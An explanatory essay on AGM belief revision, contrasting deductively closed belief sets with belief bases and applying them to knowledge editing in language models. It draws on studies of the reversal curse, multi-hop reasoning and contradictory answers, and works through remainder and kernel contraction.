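# Belief bases and deductively closed belief sets as models of what a language model knows

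## What are belief sets and belief bases, and what is a knowledge edit?

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how a body of beliefs should change when new information arrives or an old belief must be given up. Its standard theory, called AGM after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, dates from their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*, which worked out how to remove a sentence from a theory and how to add one. AGM describes a believer by a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, so the believer never overlooks a consequence. People overlook many consequences, and so do large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. A belief base, by contrast, is a set of sentences, usually finite, that need not contain its consequences.

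The choice between the two matters in practice because developers want to correct or delete single facts in a trained model without retraining it. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that this task is essentially belief revision, and that it raises the same difficulties philosophers have had with belief revision for decades.

### Sentences and their consequences

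In this tradition, a belief is a sentence of a formal language with the usual connectives: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), sentences don't capture every aspect of belief, but no better general-purpose representation is available.

A small invented family will serve as an example. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used this family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* to show that erasing one fact from a model achieves little if other facts in the model still imply it.

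- h: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- f: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- c: Camila's child is Wyatt.

Under the rule that connects the three, if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. So h and f together imply c. Stepchildren are exceptions in real families, but here the rule is a fixed part of the logic, so it has no exceptions and no change of belief can alter it. The rule works in only one direction, so h and c together do not imply f.

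The consequence operator, written Cn, is the function that takes a set of sentences to everything that follows from it. Cn({h, f}) contains h, f and c, along with endless compounds such as h ∧ c. Any such operator has to meet three conditions:

- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). Every sentence in a set follows from that set.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Extra premises never cancel a consequence.
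- Iteration: Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Drawing consequences from the consequences yields nothing that the first pass missed.

AGM also assumes that Cn includes classical propositional logic. We can add the family rule by defining Cn(A) as everything that follows classically from A together with h ∧ f → c. All three conditions still hold.

### Belief sets and belief bases

A belief set is a set K that contains all of its own logical consequences, written K = Cn(K). Such a set is also called deductively closed. It is always infinite, and most of its members are uninteresting. For example, if a person believes that Shakespeare wrote Hamlet, their belief set also contains "Either Shakespeare wrote Hamlet or Charles Dickens wrote Hamlet", and a similar sentence for every other author.

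Nobody defends deductive closure as a description of how people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an unrealistic idealization, justified because it makes the logic simpler. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave it a better defence. He took a belief set to contain the sentences that someone is committed to believing, including those the person has never thought of. On this reading, someone who misses a consequence of their beliefs fails to live up to a commitment, and the belief set is the standard they fall short of.

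Every belief base B has a corresponding belief set, Cn(B). The sentences in B are stored beliefs, and those that follow from B but are not in it are derived beliefs. Computer scientists use a similar pair of terms, explicit and implicit beliefs, as in Fermé, Herzig and Martinez (2025), *On the Logic of Theory Base Change*. The reason to distinguish them is that people hold some beliefs only because they hold others. A person believes the sentence about Shakespeare or Dickens only because they believe the one about Shakespeare, and would have no reason to keep the first if they gave up the second. A belief set does not mark this difference, as Gärdenfors (1992) acknowledges in *Belief Revision*, although he is one of AGM's three founders and generally defends belief sets.

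Bases also have the practical advantage that a computer can store them. Working out what follows from a base still takes a lot of computation, however. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) describe exact AGM revision as infeasible for large applications because of the computation it requires in the worst case. They nonetheless judge the theory of belief bases mature enough to build into working agents.

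### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM theory has three kinds of change. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. After a sentence is added to a belief set, the result has to be closed again, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). A base doesn't have to be closed, so B + p = B ∪ {p}.

Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes beliefs from K so that p no longer follows. Unlike expansion, it has no formula. Suppose someone who believes h and f, which together imply c, wants to stop believing c. They must give up h or f, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors considers this the central problem of the subject, because the choice requires further information, such as a ranking of beliefs by how much the believer would lose in giving them up. The formal constructions all take such information as an input. Some use it to choose among remainders, the largest subsets of the beliefs that do not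 imply p. Others use it to choose which beliefs to remove from each kernel, a smallest subset that implies p.

Revision, K ∗ p, adds a sentence and removes what conflicts with it. AGM builds it from the other two operations by a recipe called the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept a new sentence, the believer first removes its negation and then adds the sentence. Suppose someone who believes h and f learns ¬c, that Wyatt is not Camila's child. The first step is a contraction by c. If the believer is surer of h, which concerns Camila's marriage, than of f, which concerns Wyatt's parentage, the contraction keeps h and removes f. The believer then adds ¬c. Because h and ¬c together imply ¬f, the believer now holds that Xavier is not Wyatt's father, even though nobody told them this.

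AGM judges an operation of revision by six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The new sentence is among the beliefs afterwards. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision brings in nothing that plain expansion would not. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | Where there is no conflict, revision is expansion. |
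| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only an impossible input can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |

Gärdenfors reports a theorem that the Levi identity turns a contraction into a revision satisfying all six postulates, provided that the contraction yields a belief set, adds nothing, leaves K unchanged when p is not in it, removes p unless p is a logical truth, and treats equivalent sentences alike. The theorem does not need Recovery, AGM's further, disputed requirement that removing a sentence and adding it back restores every earlier belief.

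Success is the most controversial of the six. It requires the believer to accept any new information, but a sensible person might find some claims too implausible to accept on any evidence. The objection has less force when a developer corrects a model, because the developer wants the model to accept the correction.

The six postulates also set no lower limit on how many old beliefs survive a conflict, though they do guarantee that the new belief is accepted and that the result is consistent. Consider a believer who, on meeting any sentence p that contradicts K, keeps only p and its consequences, so that K ∗ p = Cn({p}). This satisfies all six postulates. The Levi identity yields the same result from full meet contraction, one of AGM's own constructions, which keeps only what all the remainders have in common. AGM's founders regarded this result as a defect in the construction.

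### Why contradictions are worse for belief sets

In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a principle called explosion. Suppose a set contains both f and ¬f, and let q be any sentence, such as "The moon is made of cheese". The sentence f implies f ∨ q, since a disjunction is true if at least one side is. Together, f ∨ q and ¬f imply q.

A belief set contains everything that follows from it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence of the language, and there is only one such set. Two believers therefore have the same belief set if one has contradictory beliefs about Wyatt's father and the other about the capital of Australia.

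By contrast, there are many different inconsistent bases. In {h, f, ¬f}, the contradiction is between f and ¬f, and h is not involved, so deleting either f or ¬f restores consistency. In {h, f, ¬c}, all three sentences are needed to produce the contradiction, so deleting any one of them restores consistency. To repair a base, one needs to know which sentences produce the contradiction. Closing the set loses this information, because the closed set contains every sentence, including both h and ¬h, and gives them all the same standing.

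This is also why the Levi identity removes ¬p before adding p. If K contains ¬p and one adds p first, the intermediate result is the whole language, regardless of K and p, so it contains no information about which sentences were in K to guide the removal.

A language model that gives contradictory answers about one family would, if described by a belief set in classical logic, believe every sentence, and so would every other model that contradicts itself anywhere. Levi's reading in terms of commitments does not help much, since it would still absurdly commit all these models to every sentence. One can keep closure and weaken the logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything, but this departs from AGM as its founders set it out.

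### Two bases with one closure

Consistent believers can differ in the same hidden way. Here are two bases for the family:

- Base 1 = {h, f}
- Base 2 = {h, f, c}

Their closures are identical. Everything in base 1 is in base 2, so by monotony Cn(base 1) ⊆ Cn(base 2). In the other direction, c follows from h and f, so base 2 lies inside Cn(base 1), and by monotony and iteration Cn(base 2) ⊆ Cn(base 1). A perfect reasoner would therefore give the same answer to any question about the family from either base. The bases differ only in that c is a derived belief in the first and a stored belief in the second.

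Now suppose we give up f in both bases, perhaps because the record of Wyatt's paternity turned out to be unreliable. Base 1 becomes {h}. Since c does not follow from h alone, the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child is lost too. Base 2 becomes {h, c}, which keeps that belief because h and c together do not imply f.

Both outcomes are reasonable. The first reasoner inferred that Wyatt was Camila's child from the other two facts, while the second might have read it separately on a school form. If both then learn that Xavier is not Wyatt's father, adding ¬f gives {h, ¬f} and {h, c, ¬f}. Both are consistent, but only the second reasoner still believes that Camila has a child called Wyatt.

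Two bases with the same closure can even lead to opposite beliefs after the same new information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe's base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}, where p is "The Liberal Party will support the proposal" and q is "Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it". When both men learn that p is false, Abe still believes that Smith will vote for the proposal, but Bob concludes that she will not.

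Defenders of belief sets can reply that the reasoners with base 1 and base 2 have the same beliefs but different priorities. Let K be the closure that the two family bases share. Since K contains f, it also contains c → f, which follows from f. A believer who gives up f cannot keep both c and c → f, because together they imply f. Something outside K has to determine what else the believer gives up, so of two believers with the same K, one may keep c while the other drops it. Gärdenfors cites his own arguments that belief sets together with a ranking that captures such priorities can reproduce much of the computational advantage of bases.

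The answer works within limits, and it makes part of the dispute about where to record the information. It works less well for inconsistent believers, who all have the same belief set before any ranking is added. It also makes one ordinary event hard to describe. Suppose someone tells the reasoner with base 1 that Camila's child is Wyatt. For AGM nothing has changed, since c was already in K and K + c = K. On the base account the reasoner has moved from base 1 to base 2, and will respond differently the next time someone casts doubt on f. Fermé and colleagues point out that neither framework had an operation for this kind of change. They define one, called reformulation, which turns a derived belief into a stored one without changing the closure.

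### What a knowledge edit is

A knowledge edit is a targeted change to a trained model, meant to alter one fact it states. Researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), for example, an edit consists of a subject (the United Kingdom), a relation (prime minister), the original object (Boris Johnson) and the target object (Keir Starmer). After the edit, the model should complete "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Keir Starmer". Unlearning, a related task, changes a model so that it no longer has a given piece of knowledge. An edit resembles a revision, and unlearning resembles a contraction.

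Most edits change the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced. They treat one weight matrix W in a middle layer of the network as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is a vector that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle; the matching value is a vector that encodes what the model associates with that subject. ROME computes the key k for the subject by averaging over short texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value v that makes the model predict the new object, say Paris instead of Seattle. Finally it replaces W with a new matrix W′ chosen to

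minimise ‖W′M − V‖ subject to W′k = v,

where M and V hold the keys and values already in the memory. The problem has an exact solution, which adds a single simple correction (a matrix of rank one) to W.

The edit partly resembles belief revision. The constraint W′k = v corresponds to Success, and the minimisation corresponds to keeping old beliefs where possible. But no term accounts for what follows from the new fact or what conflicts with it. Meng and colleagues note that, as a result, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits, although they are logically equivalent. Under Extensionality, one edit would be enough for both.

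Researchers usually grade an edit on three scores, whose names vary a little from paper to paper:

- Efficacy (also called reliability): how often the edited model gives the new object on the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalization: how often it does so on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Locality (also called specificity): how often its answers to unrelated questions stay as they were.

An edit's efficacy score can mislead on its own. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and counted an edit as effective if the new object became more probable than the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, scored 100 on efficacy. But on questions about similar subjects, which the edit should have left alone, the true object remained more probable in only 40.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. ROME also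 scored 100 on efficacy, but kept the figure for similar subjects at 75.4%.

Those figures come from a lenient test of one edit at a time. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied edits one after another, let the edited models write out their answers, and had another model judge the meaning. Under this test, ROME's scores fell to nearly zero. AlphaEdit, a later method, held up much better, reaching 69.5% on reliability and 55.5% on generalization with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The two studies used different models and data, so the numbers do not measure a decline, but they do show that an edit's measured success depends heavily on how it is tested.

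Ren and colleagues add a fourth score, portability, which measures whether the edit carries over to questions that take some reasoning from the new fact, and they note that many studies omit it. It is the only one of the four that tests derived beliefs, and grading it requires deciding in advance which other answers should change. Suppose a developer edits a model to change Wyatt's father from Xavier to Carlos, then asks who Camila's child is. If the model's beliefs were like base 1, the answer "Wyatt" would be left over from f and should have been removed with it. If they were like base 2, the same answer would be an independent belief that the edit should have left alone, and dropping it would be a loss of knowledge.

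## How far is a language model from being deductively closed, and does the gap matter?

Suppose a language model states that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Asked who Camila's child is, a deductively closed believer would always answer "Wyatt" at once. The model may do the same, may need to write out intermediate steps first, or may fail to reach the answer even then. Researchers call writing out these steps chain-of-thought reasoning, or "thinking" when the model does it by default.

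An immediate right answer does not show that the model inferred anything, though. The sentence about Camila's child may have been in the training data, and the model may have stored it separately, as in base 2. Good experiments on inference therefore use consequences that are unlikely to appear in the training data.

### Reversing a learned relation

If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Mary Lee Pfeiffer has a child called Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that language models often miss inferences this short. They made up facts about fictitious celebrities, paraphrased each fact 30 times without changing its order, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. Some facts put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a question followed the same order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right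 name 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0% on questions in the same order and 0.0% on reversed questions, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about, but when given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, which would lower the second score. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

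GPT-4 easily reverses a fact when it is in the prompt, so the models can make the inference, and the failure concerns facts held in the weights. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to the order in which training text presents a fact, and reports that forward and reverse accuracy become nearly equal once the training data contain both orders. Training on both orders may work by storing the reversed fact, without any inference. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods that reduce the problem and found signs that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries. The reversed fact would then be a second belief in the belief base, and the model would look deductively closed without inferring one belief from the other.

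Any test of this kind also needs a definition of what follows from what. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence is not always valid. "Xavier is Wyatt's father" implies that Wyatt is Xavier's child, not that Wyatt is Xavier's father. A failure to reverse therefore counts as a failure of closure only if the rule about inverse relations, like the family rule, is part of Cn.

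In recent models the asymmetry is much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-3, because GPT-5's training data probably contain many of the facts in both orders. In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the others, and nine models did better on them. So a model may recognise a reversed fact that it can't produce unaided, and whether it counts as having that belief depends on how the question is asked.

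### Combining two facts

Another test uses questions whose answers follow from two separate facts. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, one has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the intermediate answer, here 86, the bridge. Models often get such questions wrong even when they answer both of the single questions correctly. This shortfall is known as the compositionality gap, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as persistent.

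Shortcuts can make the gap look smaller than it is. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might say "the United States" because that country often appears near her name in training text, without working out the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

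*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) introduces a harder set of questions with the same aim. The questions chain loosely related facts, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and prize winners, so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
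|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Some errors may occur because the model lacks a single fact, not because it fails to combine two. There is also a small risk that the figure for Gemini 3 Pro is too high, because Google does not let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt forced it to start with the answer and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning could have stayed hidden. Even so, the rise since GPT-4 is large, and Greenblatt expects it to continue.

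Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 85.7% when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death. Their accuracy fell to 36.0% and 7.3% when they were asked for the element whose atomic number is that sum. These models can recall two facts side by side fairly easily, but they struggle to use a result to look up another fact. When Greenblatt put the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly. As with reversal, the model mainly has trouble with facts it must recall from its weights.

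Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, offers a partial explanation from three small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They knew 86–91% of the second facts in a set of two-hop questions, but put the two facts together only 51–55% of the time. (Those questions may allow shortcuts that Greenblatt's block, so the small models are not on a level with Gemini 3 Pro.)

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Shi took descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of" a given person and replaced the model's internal vector at the end of the description with the vector it forms when it reads the country's name. In the early to middle layers, this raised accuracy on the second hop from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far short of the 22–34% that the models reached when the question named the country. Replacing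 the vector in late layers did not help. A model that identifies the country too late has already passed the layers that would have started to use it. This would explain why it helps the model to write the country's name, which then enters at the first layer like any other text.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. A belief set can't represent this difference, because if it contains two premises, it also contains their conclusion, wherever the premises came from.

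Scale also matters, even when the prompt contains every fact the model needs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch, with up to eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens (pieces of text). Each test prompt had seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

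### How much of the gap written reasoning closes

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the failure to reverse facts and the failure to combine them among the fundamental failures of language models. It notes that written reasoning helps models combine facts because it makes the steps explicit. In the experiments with invented facts, the same models that could not combine two facts without writing out their steps combined them with high accuracy when they could.

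The most detailed figures for current models come from Calderon and colleagues. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model answers each of four questions, two in each direction, correctly more than half of the time. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26–34% of them. Thinking reduced this by more than half, to 11–12%.

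Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the difference between the two from 9 points to 2. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts that it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find a fact, since these questions do not need a chain of inference.

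The line between answering at once and reasoning is not sharp. In Greenblatt's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 46% to 60% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they let the network do more computation before it answers. What a model can infer "at once" therefore depends on the length of its prompt.

A language model cannot become deductively closed by writing out more reasoning, because a deductively closed belief set is infinite. This is a weak objection to AGM, since it applies equally to people. The measured gap is more informative. For consequences one or two inference steps away, which developers are most likely to check, the gap has become small in strong models that can write out their reasoning before answering, but it remains large in models that have to answer immediately.

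### Contradictory answers

A missing consequence leaves a gap in a model's answers, but if two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Studies measure contradictions less directly than missed inferences, but the figures for GPT-5 put bounds on how common contradictions are. Each question in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark has a single right answer, and fewer than 5% of the replies were vague or missing, so when GPT-5 failed a question, it had usually asserted something false.

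A model might answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, then name a different band when asked which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of its stored facts and the reverse questions for 74%. So for at least about 9% of the facts, it was reliably right on the direct questions but wrong at least half the time on a reverse one. The share is at most 26%, because it passed the reverse questions for the rest. With thinking, the same arithmetic gives between 2% and 7%. Such pairs of answers are contradictory only if the logic includes the assumption that each question has one right answer, just as the family example needs its rule.

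Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether an irrelevant change of context alters a model's answers. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for instance, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They drew 30 answers per question from each of 16 models and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. Answers that shifted more were more often wrong, and on a test of high-school statistics newer models shifted less than older ones. Two different answers to a question with one right answer contradict each other, so the shifts are evidence of inconsistency across contexts. But the score measures the size of the shift, not how often a model asserts both a sentence and its negation.

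A model that changes its answer need not be contradicting itself. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen models whether true statements were true. The models were right 85.7% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when the user began with words such as "I know that". A user's word is some evidence, and a believer who revises in light of it may be consistent at each moment.

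Noticing a contradiction is a different skill from avoiding one. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes an experiment with 380 sets of contradictory statements about fictional places. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency 15% of the time, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason in writing, did so 98.95% of the time. Strong reasoning models thus rarely overlook a contradiction in the text they are given. Two conflicting claims stored in a model's weights are harder to catch because they may never come up in the same conversation.

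### Levi's defence

Levi's case for belief sets rests on a distinction between commitment and performance. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, illustrates it with a person who believes that the French city of Nancy is south of Hamburg. She then learns from a map that Helsinki is north of Hamburg. From then on she is committed to believing that Nancy is south of Helsinki, even if the thought has not occurred to her. When it does occur to her, her performance improves but her commitments don't change.

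A commitment in this sense resembles a promise, and people fail to keep promises for many reasons. Levi mentions distraction, emotional storms and a lack of calculating capacity. On his reading, AGM is a theory of how commitments change and does not cover how a believer comes to fulfil them. Tamminga (2003) explains in *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* that Levi wanted to establish how knowledge should change rather than describe how it does.

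Levi's distinction between having commitments and fulfilling them fits much of the evidence on missed consequences. When a model answers a two-hop question only after writing out the steps, its weights have not changed. On Levi's view, its commitments have not changed either, and the model has only moved closer to fulfilling them. Failure on a four-hop question is a lack of calculating capacity, so neither case is a counterexample to a theory of commitments.

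Olsson argues that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes the believer at least somewhat more likely to carry it out. If we use this condition as a test, recent models mostly pass. They can often combine two facts they hold, and do so more often when they can write out the steps. The fine-tuned GPT-3 of Berglund and colleagues fails. After it learned a fact in one direction, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one when tested in the other direction. We could still say that the model was committed to the reversed fact, but the commitment had no effect on what it did.

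It is also unclear who makes the commitment. Levi introduced commitments partly because people can control them, whereas nobody directly controls a disposition to respond in a certain way. A language model does not choose what training puts into its weights. It seems more natural to attribute the commitment to the people who train and edit the model, or to treat closure as a standard by which they judge its answers. The defence still works after that change, but only as a defence of AGM as a norm for editing.

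### Why contradictions defeat the defence

On Levi's reading, a model with contradictory beliefs is still committed to every sentence, and improving its performance would not fix this. If it fulfilled all its commitments, it would assert both that Wyatt is Camila's child and that he is not.

Levi defined what a person takes to be seriously possible as whatever is consistent with their belief set. Nothing is consistent with a contradictory belief set, so it can't guide any inquiry or decision. Gärdenfors called this condition "epistemic hell". Levi accepted that people fall into it by accident, for example when a source they trust reports something that conflicts with their beliefs. He held that they must then give up some of their beliefs.

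Olsson objected that someone with contradictory beliefs would have to reason their way out from those same beliefs, which the contradiction makes useless. Levi (2003), in *Contracting From Epistemic Hell is Routine*, conceded that a person cannot leave such a state by deliberate decision, but replied that they can leave it by following a routine they adopted earlier, while their beliefs were still consistent.

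Tamminga describes three choices Levi allows a person whose beliefs have become contradictory after accepting a new report. The person can return to their old beliefs and stop trusting the source, keep the report and drop the belief that conflicts with it, or suspend judgement between the two. All three require the person to remember what they believed before and which report caused the contradiction. The contradictory belief set can't supply that information. Tamminga therefore asks how inconsistent such a state really is if the believer's memory and judgement survive it.

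A language model is in a worse position than Levi's inquirer. It was trained on the writings of millions of people who disagree with one another, so it probably never had a consistent state to return to. The developer can undo the latest edit, but the earlier version is inconsistent too.

A defender of Levi might reply that contradictory answers are themselves lapses. On this view, GPT-5 believes the fact it states in the direct order, and its wrong answer to the reverse question is a slip of recall that expresses no belief. The multiple-choice results partly support this, because models that fail to produce the reversed fact often recognise it. But the reply has to work for every contradiction in the model, since a single real one would put every sentence into the belief set. It also needs a way to decide which of two conflicting answers is the slip, and the theory of commitments offers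 none when a model gives different answers in different contexts with similar confidence.

Another option is to stop assuming that a model has one set of beliefs. Wu, Jiang and Aragam treat a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and regard different prompts as samples from different views. Each view could then have a consistent, deductively closed belief set. This preserves closure but leaves no single set K for an edit to revise. A developer who corrects a fact would have to correct it in every view.

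### A description of the model or a standard for its editor

AGM can describe what a model believes or set a standard for what an edit should achieve, and the evidence bears differently on these two uses.

Deductive closure is false as a description of what a language model knows. Failures on reversed and multi-hop questions are direct evidence against it, and successes are weaker evidence for it than they seem, since a model may have stored the consequence separately. Models come closest to closure on paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between two phrasings of their questions and found no significant difference in performance. But they compared overall scores, so a model may still answer the two phrasings of an individual fact differently. Closure describes models more accurately when they can reason in writing, but the description must then specify how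 much they may write, and AGM has no way to represent such a limit. Levi's defence does not help here because he did not defend closure as a description.

A model that misses some consequences of its beliefs does not discredit AGM as a standard. Suppose a developer changes Wyatt's father from Xavier to Carlos. The developer can use closure to work out which other answers follow from the change, and a model that misses some of them falls short of the standard. The results for unedited models are still useful because they show how much a developer can reasonably expect. If a model could not answer four-hop questions before an edit, its failure to answer them afterwards is weak evidence about the edit.

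Contradictions also weaken the standard. A revision K ∗ p starts from the model's present belief set K, and if the model contradicts itself, K is the whole language. For any consistent new sentence p, the six postulates then constrain the result very little. Inclusion requires the result to lie inside K + p, which contains every sentence, so it rules nothing out. Vacuity doesn't apply, because K contains ¬p. Closure, Success and Consistency require only a consistent belief set that contains p, and Extensionality adds only that equivalent inputs give the same result.

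An edit that taught the model that Wyatt's father is Carlos and that the capital of Australia is Sydney would therefore satisfy the postulates. Vacuity would have ruled it out if K were consistent, contained the right capital, and had no information about who Wyatt's father is. The postulates still require the edit to succeed and the result to be consistent, but they no longer require the edit to preserve any of the model's other knowledge.

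The developer can avoid this by letting K be a consistent list of facts that the model should state, closed under Cn, rather than what it does state. AGM then works as intended, but it applies to the developer's list and doesn't specify which of the model's own conflicting beliefs an edit should leave alone.

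## How does revision work on a belief base, and what does it add to AGM?

A belief base lists the sentences held in their own right, so an operation on it can remove some and keep the rest, even when the sentences in the base conflict. AGM's founders did not exclude such lists, but all their main results assumed deductive closure. Sven Ove Hansson dropped that assumption in a series of papers, including *Reversing the Levi identity* (1993), and much of the theory of base change goes back to him.

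### Remainders and partial meet contraction

Suppose a believer with base B wants to stop believing p. A remainder of B by p is a largest subset of B that does not imply p, so that putting back any other element of B would bring p back too. AGM's main construction, partial meet contraction, works on bases in three steps:

1. Find all the remainders of B by p.
2. Apply a selection function, which represents the believer's preferences and picks at least one of the remainders.
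3. Keep the sentences that all the chosen remainders have in common.

If p is a logical truth, it has no remainders and the base stays as it is.

In a simple example, Base 1 is {h, f}, where h is "Xavier is Camila's husband" and f is "Xavier is Wyatt's father." Base 2 also contains c, "Wyatt is Camila's child," which h and f together imply.

| Contraction | Remainders | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
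| Base 1 by f | {h} | {h} |
| Base 2 by f | {h, c} | {h, c} |
| Base 1 by c | {h}, {f} | {h}, {f}, ∅ |
| Base 2 by c | {h}, {f} | {h}, {f}, ∅ |

Giving up f involves no choice, since each base has only one remainder, but giving up c leaves two remainders to choose from. A believer who is surer of the marriage than of the paternity selects {h}. A believer with no preference selects both and, because they share no sentences, ends up with an empty base.

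A remainder of base 2 must not imply c. The subset {h, f} leaves out c but still implies it, so it is not a remainder. Wu and colleagues call it superficial unlearning when a language model loses a fact but keeps others that imply it.

### Kernels and incision functions

Contraction can also start from the believer's grounds for p. Hansson's *Kernel contraction* (1994) identifies the kernels of B, which are the minimal subsets that imply p. An incision function picks at least one element from every kernel, and the contraction removes exactly those elements. The remaining base does not imply p, because every kernel has lost an element.

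For c, base 1 has one kernel, {h, f}, and base 2 has two, {h, f} and {c}. The incision function must therefore remove c from base 2, along with h, f or both. The possible results are {h}, {f} and ∅, as before.

The two methods can differ when kernels overlap. Let p be "Xavier is at home" and q be "Camila is at home", and take the base {p, p ∨ q, p → q}. The believer might have seen a light in the window, which supports p ∨ q, and might know that Xavier never stays in without Camila, which supports p → q. Now the believer wants to give up q.

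The kernels are {p, p → q} and {p ∨ q, p → q}. The second means that Xavier or Camila is at home, and that if Xavier is, Camila is too. The remainders are {p, p ∨ q} and {p → q}. An incision function can break both kernels in five ways.

| Removed | Left | Also a partial meet contraction? |
|---|---|---|
| p → q | {p, p ∨ q} | Yes |
| p, p ∨ q | {p → q} | Yes |
| p, p → q | {p ∨ q} | No |
| p ∨ q, p → q | {p} | No |
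| all three | ∅ | Yes |

Partial meet contraction cannot produce {p ∨ q} or {p}, because neither set is a remainder or the intersection of the two remainders. In general, every partial meet contraction of a base is a kernel contraction, but not the other way round.

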